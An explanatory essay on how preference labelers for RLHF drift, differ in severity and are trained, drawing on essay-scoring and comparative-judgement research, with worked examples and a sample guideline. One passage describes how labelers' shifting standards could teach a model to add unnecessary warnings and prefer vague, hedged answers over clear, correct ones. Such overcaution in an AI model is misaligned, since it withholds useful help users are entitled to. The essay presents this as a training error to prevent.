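Pupils this year write about as well as pupils last year, but a developer retrains a model in order to change its answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the method, lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data. It also warns that after reinforcement learning a model may produce answers unlike those used to train the reward model. Training on the labels changes the model's answers, and rating the new answers may in turn change the labelers' standards.

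Many projects ask labelers how much better the winning answer is. "Slightly better" has no fixed size, so a labeler may judge it by the differences she is used to seeing. Suppose experts could measure the quality gap between two answers in points. In March, gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 6, and a labeler says "slightly better" below 2, "better" from 2 to 4 and "much better" above 4. By June, the weakest answers have disappeared and gaps run only from 0 to 3. If she still expects to use each label about a third of the time, her cut-offs will fall to 1 and 2.

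| Gap in quality | Label in March | Label in June, with the old cut-offs | Label in June, with the new cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| 1.5 points | Slightly better | Slightly better | Better |
| 2.5 points | Better | Better | Much better |

The winner is the same in every column, so this drift does no harm if the developer uses only the labeler's choice. But some developers train the reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores when a labeler reports a stronger preference. In that case, the June labels would exaggerate small differences. If labelers kept the old cut-offs, though, they would rate two-thirds of the June pairs "slightly better", and the scale would separate the pairs less finely.

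The findings of Levari and colleagues suggest a more serious problem, because a shift in what labelers count as a fault can change which answer they prefer. Suppose a guideline puts safety before everything else. At first, one answer in four contains dangerous advice. A year later only one in a hundred does, and a labeler starts to treat a missing "see your doctor" as dangerous. She now rejects a clear, correct answer about a mild headache in favor of a vague one with a warning. If many labelers change in this way, the next model will learn to add unnecessary warnings. However, Levari's participants judged items one at a time, while a preference labeler compares two answers. Having a second answer may steady her judgment, or she may just compare the two on the wrong basis.

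Labelers may also understand the same word differently from the start. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often read identical questions differently or form a preference on the spot. They found systematic inconsistency in two preference datasets, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is evidence of unstable judgments rather than drift, but the instability makes drift harder to detect because a changed label may only reflect an opinion that was never firm.

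If the guideline's order of priorities changes, as it did during the InstructGPT project, a labeler who keeps making the same choices will look stable but will be applying an outdated standard. Developers therefore need to store the guideline version with each label.

Few measurements of drift in preference labels have been published. The image-sorting and antithesis projects followed annotators over time, but neither asked them to choose between two model answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in labelers' states during annotation, including changes shared by several labelers, distort their choices and then the reward model. It offers a framework for auditing this risk but doesn't establish how common the problem is. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed a pool of preference labelers through several versions of a model and tested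 whether their standard changed.

### Rescoring old pairs

Suppose labelers called one answer "slightly better" in 40% of pairs in March and 60% in June. The model's answers may have become more alike, or the labelers may have changed what they mean by the phrase. To find out, the developer can put a random sample of March pairs into the June queue without marking them as old.

If labelers again call 40% of the March pairs "slightly better", the change came from the new answers, but if they call 60% of them "slightly better", the labelers' standard changed. A result of 50% would suggest both. The margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 March pairs, and using 400 would halve it.

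Testing programmes use the same method. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* re-scored the first year of a statewide test before comparing it with the second, to separate a change in the raters from a change in pupils' performance. The Center for Assessment describes a simple adjustment in which a later group of raters re-scores a representative sample and the programme corrects the later results by the difference in average scores. The correction only makes the two groups comparable, and it works the same way whether the earlier scoring was better or worse.

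A programme has to choose carefully which old responses to rescore. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that, depending on the choice, the usual analysis can indicate harsher scoring, more lenient scoring or no change.

Suppose half of all preference pairs have a clear winner and half are close, and labelers identify each kind correctly 80% of the time. In June, the developer relabels 100 pairs that labelers called "clear" in March. About 80 of them are clear, and the other 20 are close pairs that the March labelers misjudged. If the June labelers have the same standard and skill, they will call 64 of the 80 clear, along with 4 of the 20. The number of these pairs called clear falls from 100 to 68 without any drift.

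Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by using a second score from the first occasion. If a second labeler in March had also called about 68 of those 100 pairs clear, the June result would show no change. Projects that collect three judgments per pair already have the labels for this comparison. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, methods based on this comparison detected drift well and rarely raised false alarms.

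When the guidelines change, the developer should also have labelers judge some old pairs just before the new rules arrive and others from the same batch just afterwards. Any change in their judgments before the switch is drift, and a sudden difference at the switch is mostly due to the new rules. Including a few old pairs in every new batch would provide these comparisons routinely.

If labelers now judge the old pairs differently, a trainer can retrain them on the original examples and have them relabel the pairs that the drift affected. If the model's answers have changed instead, retraining on the original examples may not help much, because those examples were chosen for a weaker model. Labelers then need new examples that show how the existing standard applies to better answers.

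## Which rater effects survive when raters compare instead of score

When labelers choose between two answers instead of scoring them, their strictness hardly affects the labels, but other rater effects remain, including the effect of what they value in an answer. A labeling company that copied an essay-scoring course could therefore spend hours on strictness and too little time on what labelers value.

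### Why severity cancels

Suppose answers A and B have qualities a and b, and a labeler has severity s. Each answer looks worse to her by s, so she sees a − s and b − s. The gap between them is

(a − s) − (b − s) = a − b

Her severity has dropped out. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for paired comparisons, turns the gap into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

P(A beats B) is the chance that she chooses A, a and b are the two qualities in logits, and e is about 2.718. Developers train reward models with the same formula, replacing a and b with the model's scores for the two answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, shows that Bradley-Terry is a Rasch model in which a second competitor replaces the test question. The many-facet Rasch equation for scores includes the rater's severity, but Bradley-Terry has no term for the labeler.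 That is why Rater A in the earlier three-answer example put every pair in the right order.

Severity on a single criterion also cancels, as long as it takes the same amount off every answer. Giving a criterion more weight can look like severity in a set of scores, but it doesn't cancel. Suppose a labeler takes off two points for each factual error, while her colleagues take off one. If answer A has three errors and B has one, the errors put A four points behind for her and two points behind for them. If A is three points better on everything else combined, they choose A and she chooses B.

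Central tendency can also disappear. A labeler who halves every answer's distance from the middle of the scale still puts the answers in the right order. But if she gives every answer a 4 because she can't tell good from bad, she will have the same trouble comparing pairs.

### What remains in the choice

A fuller model of one labeler's choice includes what she values and how she works:

log-odds of choosing A = consistency × (accuracy weight × accuracy gap + warmth weight × warmth gap + length pull × length gap) + order bonus

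The log-odds are in logits, and each gap is A's value minus B's. If the rater favours the answer she reads first, the order bonus is positive when A came first and negative when B did. Severity is still absent from the equation, but every term in it can change her choice.

The weights matter even when labelers agree about every quality of both answers.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
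|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Answer B | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.5 |

A labeler who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 chooses A, and one who weights the two criteria equally chooses B. The choice changes from B to A when the weight on accuracy passes 0.6.

A surface feature can also change which answer a labeler picks from the same pair. If the first labeler unknowingly adds 0.6 points for bullet points and only B has them, B's total rises to 6.9 and she picks B. If both answers have bullet points, both totals rise by 0.6 and her choice doesn't change.

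Inconsistency brings a labeler's choices closer to chance. When one answer is better by one logit, a labeler with a consistency of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one who is half as consistent picks it 62% of the time. If appearing first gives an answer a bonus of half a logit, a labeler picks the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time. A new model that was no better than the old one would then win 62% of comparisons if the developer always showed its answer first.

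Shuffling the answers with software turns any advantage an answer gets from its position into a little extra noise, and collecting more labels reduces the effect of random inconsistency. Neither helps when most labelers make the same mistake in weighting criteria or favor longer answers. Training should focus on these shared biases and can mostly leave out practice in being stricter or more lenient.

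To teach weights, a trainer needs practice pairs in which the answers have different strengths. If one answer is both more accurate and warmer, labelers with any positive weights will choose it, so their choices don't show which weights they use. Suppose the target weight for accuracy is 0.7. The pair in the table identifies labelers who give accuracy less than 0.6. In a second pair, C scores 7 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, while D scores 6 and 7, so labelers who give accuracy more than 0.8 will choose C. A labeler who picks A and D is within the right range, between 0.6 and 0.8. Trainers would need several pairs of each kind, because a single choice could be a slip.

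Real judgments don't always follow a weighted sum of qualities. Under the guideline in the rice example, no amount of helpful detail could make up for a dangerous instruction. When labelers in a pool weight qualities differently, their combined votes can also form a pattern that no single quality score could explain. Suppose three labelers rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each labeler is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Stanford AIMS Lab treats such cycles as a sign that the comparison involves more than one quality. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would give all three answers the same score, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the labelers saw no difference.

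### How strictness comes back

Severity cancels only when one person judges both answers and reports nothing except the winner. Many projects ask for more than that.

When labelers grade how much better one response is, they can differ in their cut-offs for "much better". If one requires a gap of three points and another requires one, they will describe a two-point gap differently. This strictness doesn't cancel out because the labeler applies it to the gap between the responses, not to each response. Central tendency also returns when a labeler calls nearly every winner "slightly better". Neither these habits nor drifting cut-offs matter if the developer trains only on the choices, but the developer then loses any real information in the grades.

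The same caution can affect comparisons when labelers are allowed to declare ties. Suppose one labeler declares 20 ties in 100 pairs and another declares 55. If the developer discards ties, the first contributes 80 choices and the second 45. The first labeler's views on accuracy and warmth then have nearly twice as much influence on the reward model, even though she may not be a better judge.

A labeler's severity fully affects Likert ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the many-facet Rasch model, which includes a severity term, to both human and AI raters of summaries. If the same person rates two answers and the developer uses only the difference, most of that person's severity cancels out, as it does in a direct comparison. But a lenient labeler may give both answers a 5, which hides the difference between them. If different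 people rate the two answers, their severity doesn't cancel out, but the statistical adjustment used for essay scorers can help.

AI graders can differ widely in severity even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, a gap large enough to decide who fails at a pass mark. Calibrating the models against essays that people had scored cut the highest share of false fails from 56% to 10%. Calibration removed each model's general severity but not its particular disagreements with other graders, which pairwise comparison would also have left in place.

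Pass-or-fail items are the hardest case because strictness can reverse the winner. In a rating task of this type, Sachdeva and Boudol define severity as a higher threshold for applying a label. Suppose three labelers all see A and B as in the earlier table, where A has 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and B has 6 and 7. They differ only in the lowest quality they will pass.

| Lowest quality that passes | A passes on | B passes on | More passes |
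|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accuracy | Accuracy and warmth | B |
| 7 | Accuracy | Warmth | Tie |
| 8 | Accuracy | Neither | A |

When a labeler marks two answers pass or fail against a checklist, her severity doesn't cancel out, even though she holds both to the same standard, because a pass doesn't show how far above the line an answer was. Projects that use checklists therefore need to train labelers in how strict to be, preferably with examples that barely pass or barely fail.

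### The case for comparing essays

Education researchers call the same method comparative judgement. Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, proposed it as a replacement for marking questions separately and adding up the marks. He also argued that comparison reduces the need for training. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, argue that comparison by design cancels examiners' individual biases, which is also the aim of mark schemes, examiner training and the adjustment of marks. According to *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021), judges need so little training that schools can involve more of their teachers.

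Comparison has produced strong results in some studies. In an Australian study that Whitehouse and Pollitt describe, 20 staff from one school, mostly teachers, compared 30 stories by pupils aged 6 to 12. Their scale correlated at 0.92 with an experienced examiner's marks. In a British design and technology project, 28 teachers produced a ranking with a reliability of 0.95 after one day of training. But they spent half of that day matching the criteria to evidence in pupils' portfolios, so they did receive some training in the standard.

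Whitehouse and Pollitt asked 23 teachers and examiners to compare 564 geography essays about river flooding. The judges made 3,519 comparisons, only 2.2% of all possible pairs. Sixteen judges had attended a training day. The other seven couldn't attend, so they had a phone briefing of about 40 minutes on the software and on comparing in general. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well their choices fitted everyone else's.

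That is weak evidence against training. The judges weren't randomly assigned, and groups of 16 and 7 were probably too small to detect a difference under about 1.3 standard deviations. The outcome was also consistency with other judges, which doesn't show whether the training day brought anyone closer to the official standard.

The ranking had a reported reliability of 0.97 but a correlation of only 0.63 with the essays' original marks. Unreliable marking explains part of the gap. Two examiners' marks for a similar question had correlated at 0.59, and with marks that unreliable, the ranking's correlation with them could hardly have exceeded 0.76 even if judges and examiners valued the same things. But the judges' comments suggest that they valued different things. Several judges praised the strength or complexity of an argument, though the words "argue" and "argument" did not appear in the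 mark scheme. Comparing essays removed the effect of the judges' severity but still let them decide how much weight to give each quality of an essay.

### Reliability that luck can produce

The figure of 0.97 is also suspect because the software chose the pairs adaptively. After a few early rounds, it matched essays that seemed close in quality, so that judges didn't waste time on obvious pairs. The usual measure, scale separation reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error:

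reliability = (spread² − error²) / spread²

The estimates for the geography essays had a standard deviation of 4.96 logits and a typical error of 0.81, which gives a reliability of 0.97. If those estimates followed a bell curve, judges would agree on the better essay at least 99 times in 100 for half of all randomly chosen pairs. That is hard to believe, because examiners agreed so poorly on these essays.

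Adaptive pairing can inflate the spread of ratings by building on chance wins. Suppose judges toss a coin for every pair. Some essays win their first three comparisons by chance, and the software then matches them with other lucky essays. They win only about half of these later comparisons, but the model also rates their opponents highly, so their own ratings stay high. With random pairing, a lucky essay would soon lose to ordinary ones, and its rating would fall back towards the average.

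Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, confirmed in simulations that adaptive designs can inflate reliability. Even random data could produce a value above 0.8. A later experiment with English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16, found inflation with real judges. The adaptive design gave a reliability of 0.97, but a check in which judges compared every possible pair from a subset of the essays lowered the estimate to 0.84. A non-adaptive design gave only 0.72, yet its scale agreed slightly better with outside measures. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) adds that this kind of bias may change the order of the essays, and that existing corrections don't adequately address it.

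Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, 77 of them from education. Among sets with similar numbers of comparisons per item, average reliability was 0.92 for adaptive designs and 0.85 for the others. They also describe Verhavert and colleagues' (2019) meta-analysis of 49 non-adaptive assessments, in which each piece of work had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items, which puts each item in about 20 comparisons because each comparison involves two items.

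Even without adaptive pairing, reliability can be high when judges disagree. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* notes that reliability may be overestimated when raters have different ideas of quality. A more direct test is to split the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices and correlate the two scales. In one set with nine novice judges, the reported reliability was 0.76, but the two halves correlated at 0.26. Adjusting for the smaller number of judges in each half raises the correlation to about 0.41. An AI developer can run the same test on any pool of labelers who have compared enough of the same answers.

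### Judges who do not fit

In comparative judgement, too, misfit shows which judges depart from the model's predictions. Each decision gets a surprise score, which is the squared gap between result and prediction, divided by the variance expected for that pair. If the model gives essay A a 90% chance of beating essay B, picking A gets a surprise score of 0.11 and picking B gets 9. A judge who goes against such predictions one time in ten, the rate the model predicts, averages exactly 1. Whitehouse and Pollitt used a version that gives more weight to close pairs.

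Whitehouse and Pollitt's judges averaged 0.78, and four were flagged for unusually high scores. Teachers who taught only younger pupils fitted worst, which Whitehouse and Pollitt took as evidence that judges should teach at the level they are judging. Only two of the 23 judges were such teachers, so the conclusion needs more support. Misfitting judges also tended to be slow, with a correlation of 0.60 between a judge's misfit and the median time she took. Labeling projects that flag only hasty choices would miss such judges. The slowest judge fitted well, though, and had been using the time to critique the exam's objectives.

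A labeler can have a high misfit score because she is careless, because she weights qualities unusually, or because she is a pharmacist who notices errors that everyone else misses. The pattern of her surprising choices is more informative than the score. If she disagrees with the pool mainly by choosing warmer but less accurate answers, she probably gives warmth more weight, and a trainer can discuss that with her. If her surprising choices are spread evenly across all kinds of pairs, she may be tired or rushing.

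### Would untrained labelers do?

The essay research supports dropping severity training for labelers who only pick a winner, but it doesn't show that they can skip training in what to value. Most of the judges in that research were teachers or examiners. *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?* (Leech and Chambers, 2022) describes comparative judgement as relying on a judge's "internalised sense" of better work in their subject. Teachers acquire that sense over years in the classroom. New labelers who compare answers about tax, poetry and computer code have no such shared background.

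*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* also observes that most exercises include some training on which aspects of a performance to consider. It argues that comparing doesn't necessarily improve people's judgments. The method benefits from more judgments and from statistical models that adjust for differences in severity, and scores from several markers can be just as useful after similar adjustment. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) likewise finds that the literature treats the psychological case for comparison superficially. If comparing doesn't make people more perceptive, a labeler who would overlook a wrong dose when scoring an answer may also overlook it when comparing two answers.

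An essay in these studies is typically placed on the scale using 20 or more comparisons, often by many judges, whose odd preferences partly cancel. Each answer in an InstructGPT ranking was in only three to eight comparisons, all reflecting how one labeler weighed different qualities. The reward model averages over many labelers when it learns from similar answers, but any preference they share remains, and even the split-group test would not detect it.

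The evidence about laypeople is also mixed. In three of the sets that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, members of the public compared coffee, ice cream or pizza. Reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons, perhaps because people like different foods. Such disagreement isn't an error if the aim is to learn what people like, so Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models from visitors' choices between two answers, can use untrained judges. But a developer that wants accuracy to count for more than warmth in medical answers has to teach its labelers that priority.

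## Whose standard raters are trained to

A developer who teaches labelers to put accuracy above warmth has already decided that accuracy matters more. Whoever sets a target score makes the same kind of decision. When researchers report that training made raters more accurate, they usually mean that the raters' scores moved closer to those of the experts who set the targets. The raters might have moved just as readily towards experts who were wrong. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment with a computer game, two groups learned different rules for choosing the better path, and each group's choices moved towards the rule it had learned.

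### Where target scores come from

Psychologists long called target scores "true scores". In 1988, Sulsky and Balzer objected that researchers defined true scores in different ways, that the experts who supplied them disagreed, and that the numbers did not match the idea behind the name. A true score should reflect how well someone actually performed, but in practice it is the opinion of a few people with more training or a better view.

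The training experiments support the complaint about definitions. Borman averaged the ratings of 14 experts, Hoffman and colleagues used one set of ratings that three graduate students had agreed on, and Stamoulis averaged the ratings of 193 other students. Grabowski, Greene and colleagues describe a kind of frame-of-reference training in which the managers set the standard themselves. The managers rate written cases separately, those who differ from the majority explain why, and the group settles on common ratings.

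The method used to set a standard from experts' scores can determine which labelers count as accurate. Suppose three experts score an answer 6, 6 and 2 out of 7, and only the one who gave the 2 has noticed a false claim. A labeler who also noticed it and gave a 2 would be 2.7 points off the experts' average of 4.7 and 4 points off their median of 6. If the experts discuss the answer, though, the third may persuade the others to give it a 2, and the labeler would then match the standard exactly.

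Researchers may also set aside items that experts disagree on, as Raczynski did with essays that split his experts evenly. It is least clear what a trainer should teach about those essays.

Borman had a partial answer to these objections, because he could check his experts' ratings against the levels of skill written into the actors' scripts. An AI developer can sometimes make a similar check by running code or looking up a date, but there is no such check for whether an answer is too blunt.

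Employers can reply that they need a shared standard more than accuracy. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) presents both sides of a debate among psychologists and managers. Opponents of ratings argued that accuracy is prohibitively difficult to measure directly in a real workplace, and that different measures of it are often unrelated. Defenders replied that people in an organisation will judge one another anyway, so the organisation needs a common language and common perceptions of what is important. According to the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991), management researchers have studied how appraisal reinforces the beliefs of an organisation and its employees. If that is the purpose of appraisal, then rater training is supposed to spread the employer's view.

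A delivery company may decide that a driver who phones customers about a delay deserves a higher mark than one who drives too fast to avoid it. Drivers can then learn the rule, and managers can apply it to everyone. But agreement among the managers doesn't show that the rule is good. If the calls annoy customers, well-trained managers will consistently reward the wrong drivers.

### Reliability against legitimate readings

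Critics of essay scoring argued that training could suppress legitimate ways of reading. Their dispute with the testing programmes was over reliability (whether another rater would give the same score) and validity (whether the score supports the conclusions people draw from it). Charney argued in 1984 that agreement among trained scorers doesn't establish validity, because they may be agreeing about superficial features such as length or handwriting. Huot complained in 1990 that researchers had paid far more attention to reliability than to validity. Moss argued in 1994 that assessors could sometimes do without reliability in the usual sense. She proposed that readers who know a student's circumstances should study a range of the student's work and debate what it shows, and she treated their disagreements as part of the evidence.

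Testing programmes answer that candidates deserve equal treatment. Suppose two candidates write equally good essays with lively arguments and loose structures. One essay passes because its reader prizes argument, and the other fails because its reader prizes structure. Both readings may be legitimate, but the second candidate failed because of the reader she happened to get. She also can't prepare for a standard that only her reader knows. Moss's readers, who know the candidates, might treat her better, but a national examination can rarely find such readers.

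The Norwegian panel shows that raters can still read the same essay differently after a great deal of training. Skar and Jølle asked seven members to think aloud about an essay on why smoking was once more acceptable. One member saw a clear structure with an opening and a conclusion, while another thought the two were poorly linked. One found the language too much like speech, and another praised words such as "nicotine". Asked for the single hallmark of good writing, two members named structure, two named communication and two named content. The seventh answered, "Something that strikes you". He was the harshest of the eight members whose ratings Skar and Jølle compared, but he showed no significant bias on any of the six criteria. His unorthodox idea of quality therefore did not give his scores an unusual pattern.

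A programme can keep such differences and still treat candidates fairly by using more readers. The reliability of one panel member's ratings was 0.61, and that of all eight combined was 0.93. By the same formula, two readers would reach about 0.76 and four about 0.86. Each panel member earned €10 per text, so one more reader for all 702 texts in the 2015 test would have cost about €7,000. At that rate, an extra reader for 60,000 candidates with two essays each would cost €1.2 million. A testing programme that trains its scorers towards one reading is therefore partly saving money. Averaging readers' scores wouldn't fully satisfy Moss, since the readers never have to answer one another's arguments.

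A candidate who needs a pass to enter university has a strong claim to be judged by the same standard as everyone else, while a teacher who wants to know how an essay strikes its readers would learn more from seeing where those readers disagree. Preference labels can be used to apply a common standard or to record disagreement, and developers often don't say which they intend.

### Extension, evidence or authority

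Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers. As an extension of the designers, a labeler judges as they would if they had the time, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. As a source of evidence, she tells them something they may not know about the facts or about what a community thinks. They would be irrational to ignore her answer just because they had expected a different one. As an authority, she helps decide what the system should do. She belongs to a group that represents the public, and her vote counts because of who she is. Coyne compares this group to a small legislature.

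Ouyang and colleagues described the extension role openly when they wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When Bai and colleagues trained a "helpful" and "harmless" assistant at Anthropic in 2022, they instead "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", and they did not select workers for agreement. Coyne assigns these workers the evidence role, but adds that the researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own.

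Coyne writes mainly about how developers should select, instruct and check labelers, but his distinctions also have consequences for training.

| Labeler's role | What training should fix | What training should leave alone | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Any departure from their standard, including wrong priorities | Her freedom to report that the guideline seems mistaken | Target choices set by the designers |
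| Evidence about facts | Careless reading, poor fact-checking, too much trust in fluent prose | Her own conclusion, reached before she hears anyone else's | Verified facts, and agreement between labelers |
| Evidence about a community | Confusion about whether the question asks for her own view or most people's | Her opinion | Repeated items and obvious cases |
| Authority to decide | Ignorance of what her vote will change, and of the main arguments | Her verdict and her priorities | Whether the group represents the public |

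When labelers provide evidence about facts, they need to reach their conclusions independently so that their mistakes can cancel out. If each of three labelers is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. If training raises each labeler's accuracy to 75% and their mistakes remain unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if they learned the same blind spots from one trainer and make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right only 75% of the time, which is worse than before the training. Real cases will fall between these extremes.

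The authority role places the strictest limits on training. Coyne considers it incompatible with the extension role, because designers who choose like-minded labelers, calibrate them with worked examples and overrule them remove the independence that authority requires. A developer who did this and then claimed that the public had shaped its model would appear to shift some of the responsibility for harmful answers onto the labelers. Few current projects could claim that their labelers have authority anyway, because a pool of 40 contractors hired for their skills does not represent the public, however little training they receive.

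A labeler can learn which role she has from the wording of the question. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for extension, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for evidence about a community, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" for authority. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but were not told whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suspects that such vague instructions partly explain why labelers often disagree. If he is right, a developer should decide whose standard labelers are to apply before paying for more training.

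### How a guideline changes disagreement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) drew a similar distinction some years before Coyne. In prescriptive annotation, people apply the one view spelled out in the guideline. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive annotation corresponds closely to Coyne's extension role, and descriptive annotation to evidence about a community. Coyne also distinguishes asking people for their opinion from letting them decide.

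Röttger and colleagues also measured how much disagreement a guideline can remove. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
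| The same question about criteria, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guideline cut the chance that two annotators would disagree about a post from about 26% to 6%. The impersonal question and short definition had no such effect, so most of the reduction must have come from the guideline's details. The two statistics imply that the less common label made up about 20% of labels in the groups without the guideline and 17% in the group with it, so annotators did not reach agreement simply by giving nearly every post the same label.

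The annotators who used the guideline may have kept their own opinions. Nobody asked them what they personally felt, so the experiment shows only that their opinions disappeared from the data. That is a success for a company that moderates posts under a published policy, but the 93.7% figure would be useless to a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful. Because the experiment concerned hate speech, its result can't be used to estimate how much a guideline would narrow people's choices between two chatbot answers.

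*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies the same distinction to the definition of hate and suggests a looser definition for descriptive work and a prescriptive guideline for content moderation.

The purpose of the data also determines whether a pattern in the labels is a mistake. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. That finding is worth keeping in a survey of opinion, but in a moderation system it is a bias that would block harmless posts, and a trainer should try to remove it. Targeted instructions have reduced the bias but not eliminated it.

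### Boiling water and a broken promise

Two invented pairs of answers show how the same training can improve one set of labels and make another worse. In the first pair, a user asks whether pasta takes longer to cook high in the mountains. Answer A says it cooks faster because water boils at a higher temperature there. Answer B, which is correct, says it takes longer because water boils at a lower temperature.

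In the second pair, a man writes that he promised his dying father never to sell the family farm. The farm now loses money every year, and he wants to pay for his daughter's nursing training. He asks whether it would be wrong to sell. Answer A advises him to keep his promise as long as the family can manage. Answer B says he may sell, because his father couldn't have foreseen the losses. Both answers are polite, equally long and free of factual errors.

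Suppose 60 of 100 labelers choose B in each pair. After the trainer sets B as the target for both pairs and explains why, 90 choose B in each, so measured accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. In the pasta pair, 30 people have stopped making a mistake about boiling water, whereas in the farm pair, 30 people who thought a promise to a dying man should be kept have adopted the trainer's opinion, or at least reported it. A reward model fitted to these choices would score B about 0.4 points higher than the other response before the training and 2.2 points higher after it. For the farm pair, the larger gap would reflect near-agreement on a view that 40 of the 100 labelers had first rejected.

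A guideline could treat the two pairs differently.

1. Check the factual claims in both answers. If only one answer contains an error that could mislead the user, mark the sentence and choose the other answer.
2. If neither does, ask whether people who accept the same facts could still reasonably disagree about what the user should do. If so, mark the pair "values".
3. In a "values" pair, choose the answer you would rather the assistant gave. There is no correct choice, and nobody will score yours.
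4. If you don't understand the question or the answers, skip the pair.

Labelers should practise the first two steps on pairs with target choices and get feedback on their mistakes. For the third step, they need to practise only how to record a choice, because discussing practice pairs about promises would start to teach them what to think.

The second step is the hardest to get right. A developer that marks too many pairs as "values" treats popular mistakes as legitimate preferences, such as the belief that pasta cooks faster in the mountains. If it marks too few, it treats its own moral views as facts. Some questions involve both facts and values. Coyne discusses whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that who won is a factual question, but would let representatives of the public decide whether the model takes a stance.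 A guideline should therefore separate the two questions, so that a vote on whether the model should answer doesn't determine what it treats as true.

A developer could also decide that its assistant should never tell the man what to do about the farm, and should instead explain the reasons for keeping the promise and the reasons for selling. It could then properly train labelers to choose the answer in this pair that fits that policy. Coyne accepts that companies have an interest in how their models talk to users, and that the extension role keeps responsibility clearly with the companies. He recommends dividing annotation into dimensions, such as factual accuracy, offensiveness and style, and giving each its own labeler selection, instructions and checks. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts.

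### Keeping disagreement without keeping mistakes

Some minority labels come from labelers who misread the question or clicked at random. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive annotation makes it hard to tell such errors from real differences of belief. Low agreement doesn't distinguish the two, because either could cause it.

Obvious cases are more useful for spotting careless labelers. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight rated support for mass murder as very harmful. A labeler who prefers an answer that encourages mass murder is probably not paying attention, so the developer has a reason to check the rest of her work. Repeating pairs also helps, though a labeler may honestly change her mind. Removing her because she is often in the minority would be a mistake, since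 it would delete the views the developer wanted to collect. Filtering can change results considerably, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they removed inconsistent annotators.

Three labels per pair are too few to measure how opinion divides. If 70% of people prefer one answer, three randomly chosen labelers will all agree 37% of the time, and a majority of them will prefer the less popular answer 22% of the time. With 100 people, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. A developer who can't afford large, representative groups for every pair could use them for a few contested ones.

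The developer should keep the individual labels as well as the majority verdict. Röttger and colleagues cite work on detecting abusive language in which models that learned each annotator's labels separately were better at predicting even a single combined label. Coyne describes jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups determine a verdict and in what proportions. Neither approach is possible once the developer has discarded the minority's labels.

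Training about facts may still influence opinions. A trainer whose practice pairs always favor the more cautious answer may teach caution along with fact-checking. Labelers might pick up a trainer's leanings, much as annotators who see a language model's suggestions pick up the model's. Coyne calls for research on how instructions affect how annotators approach their work. A developer could do some of this cheaply by randomly assigning labelers to take the factual training or start without it, then showing both groups the farm pair. If 60% of the untrained group and 75% of the trained group said he could sell, the training would have unintentionally taught a moral view. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 150 people in each group.
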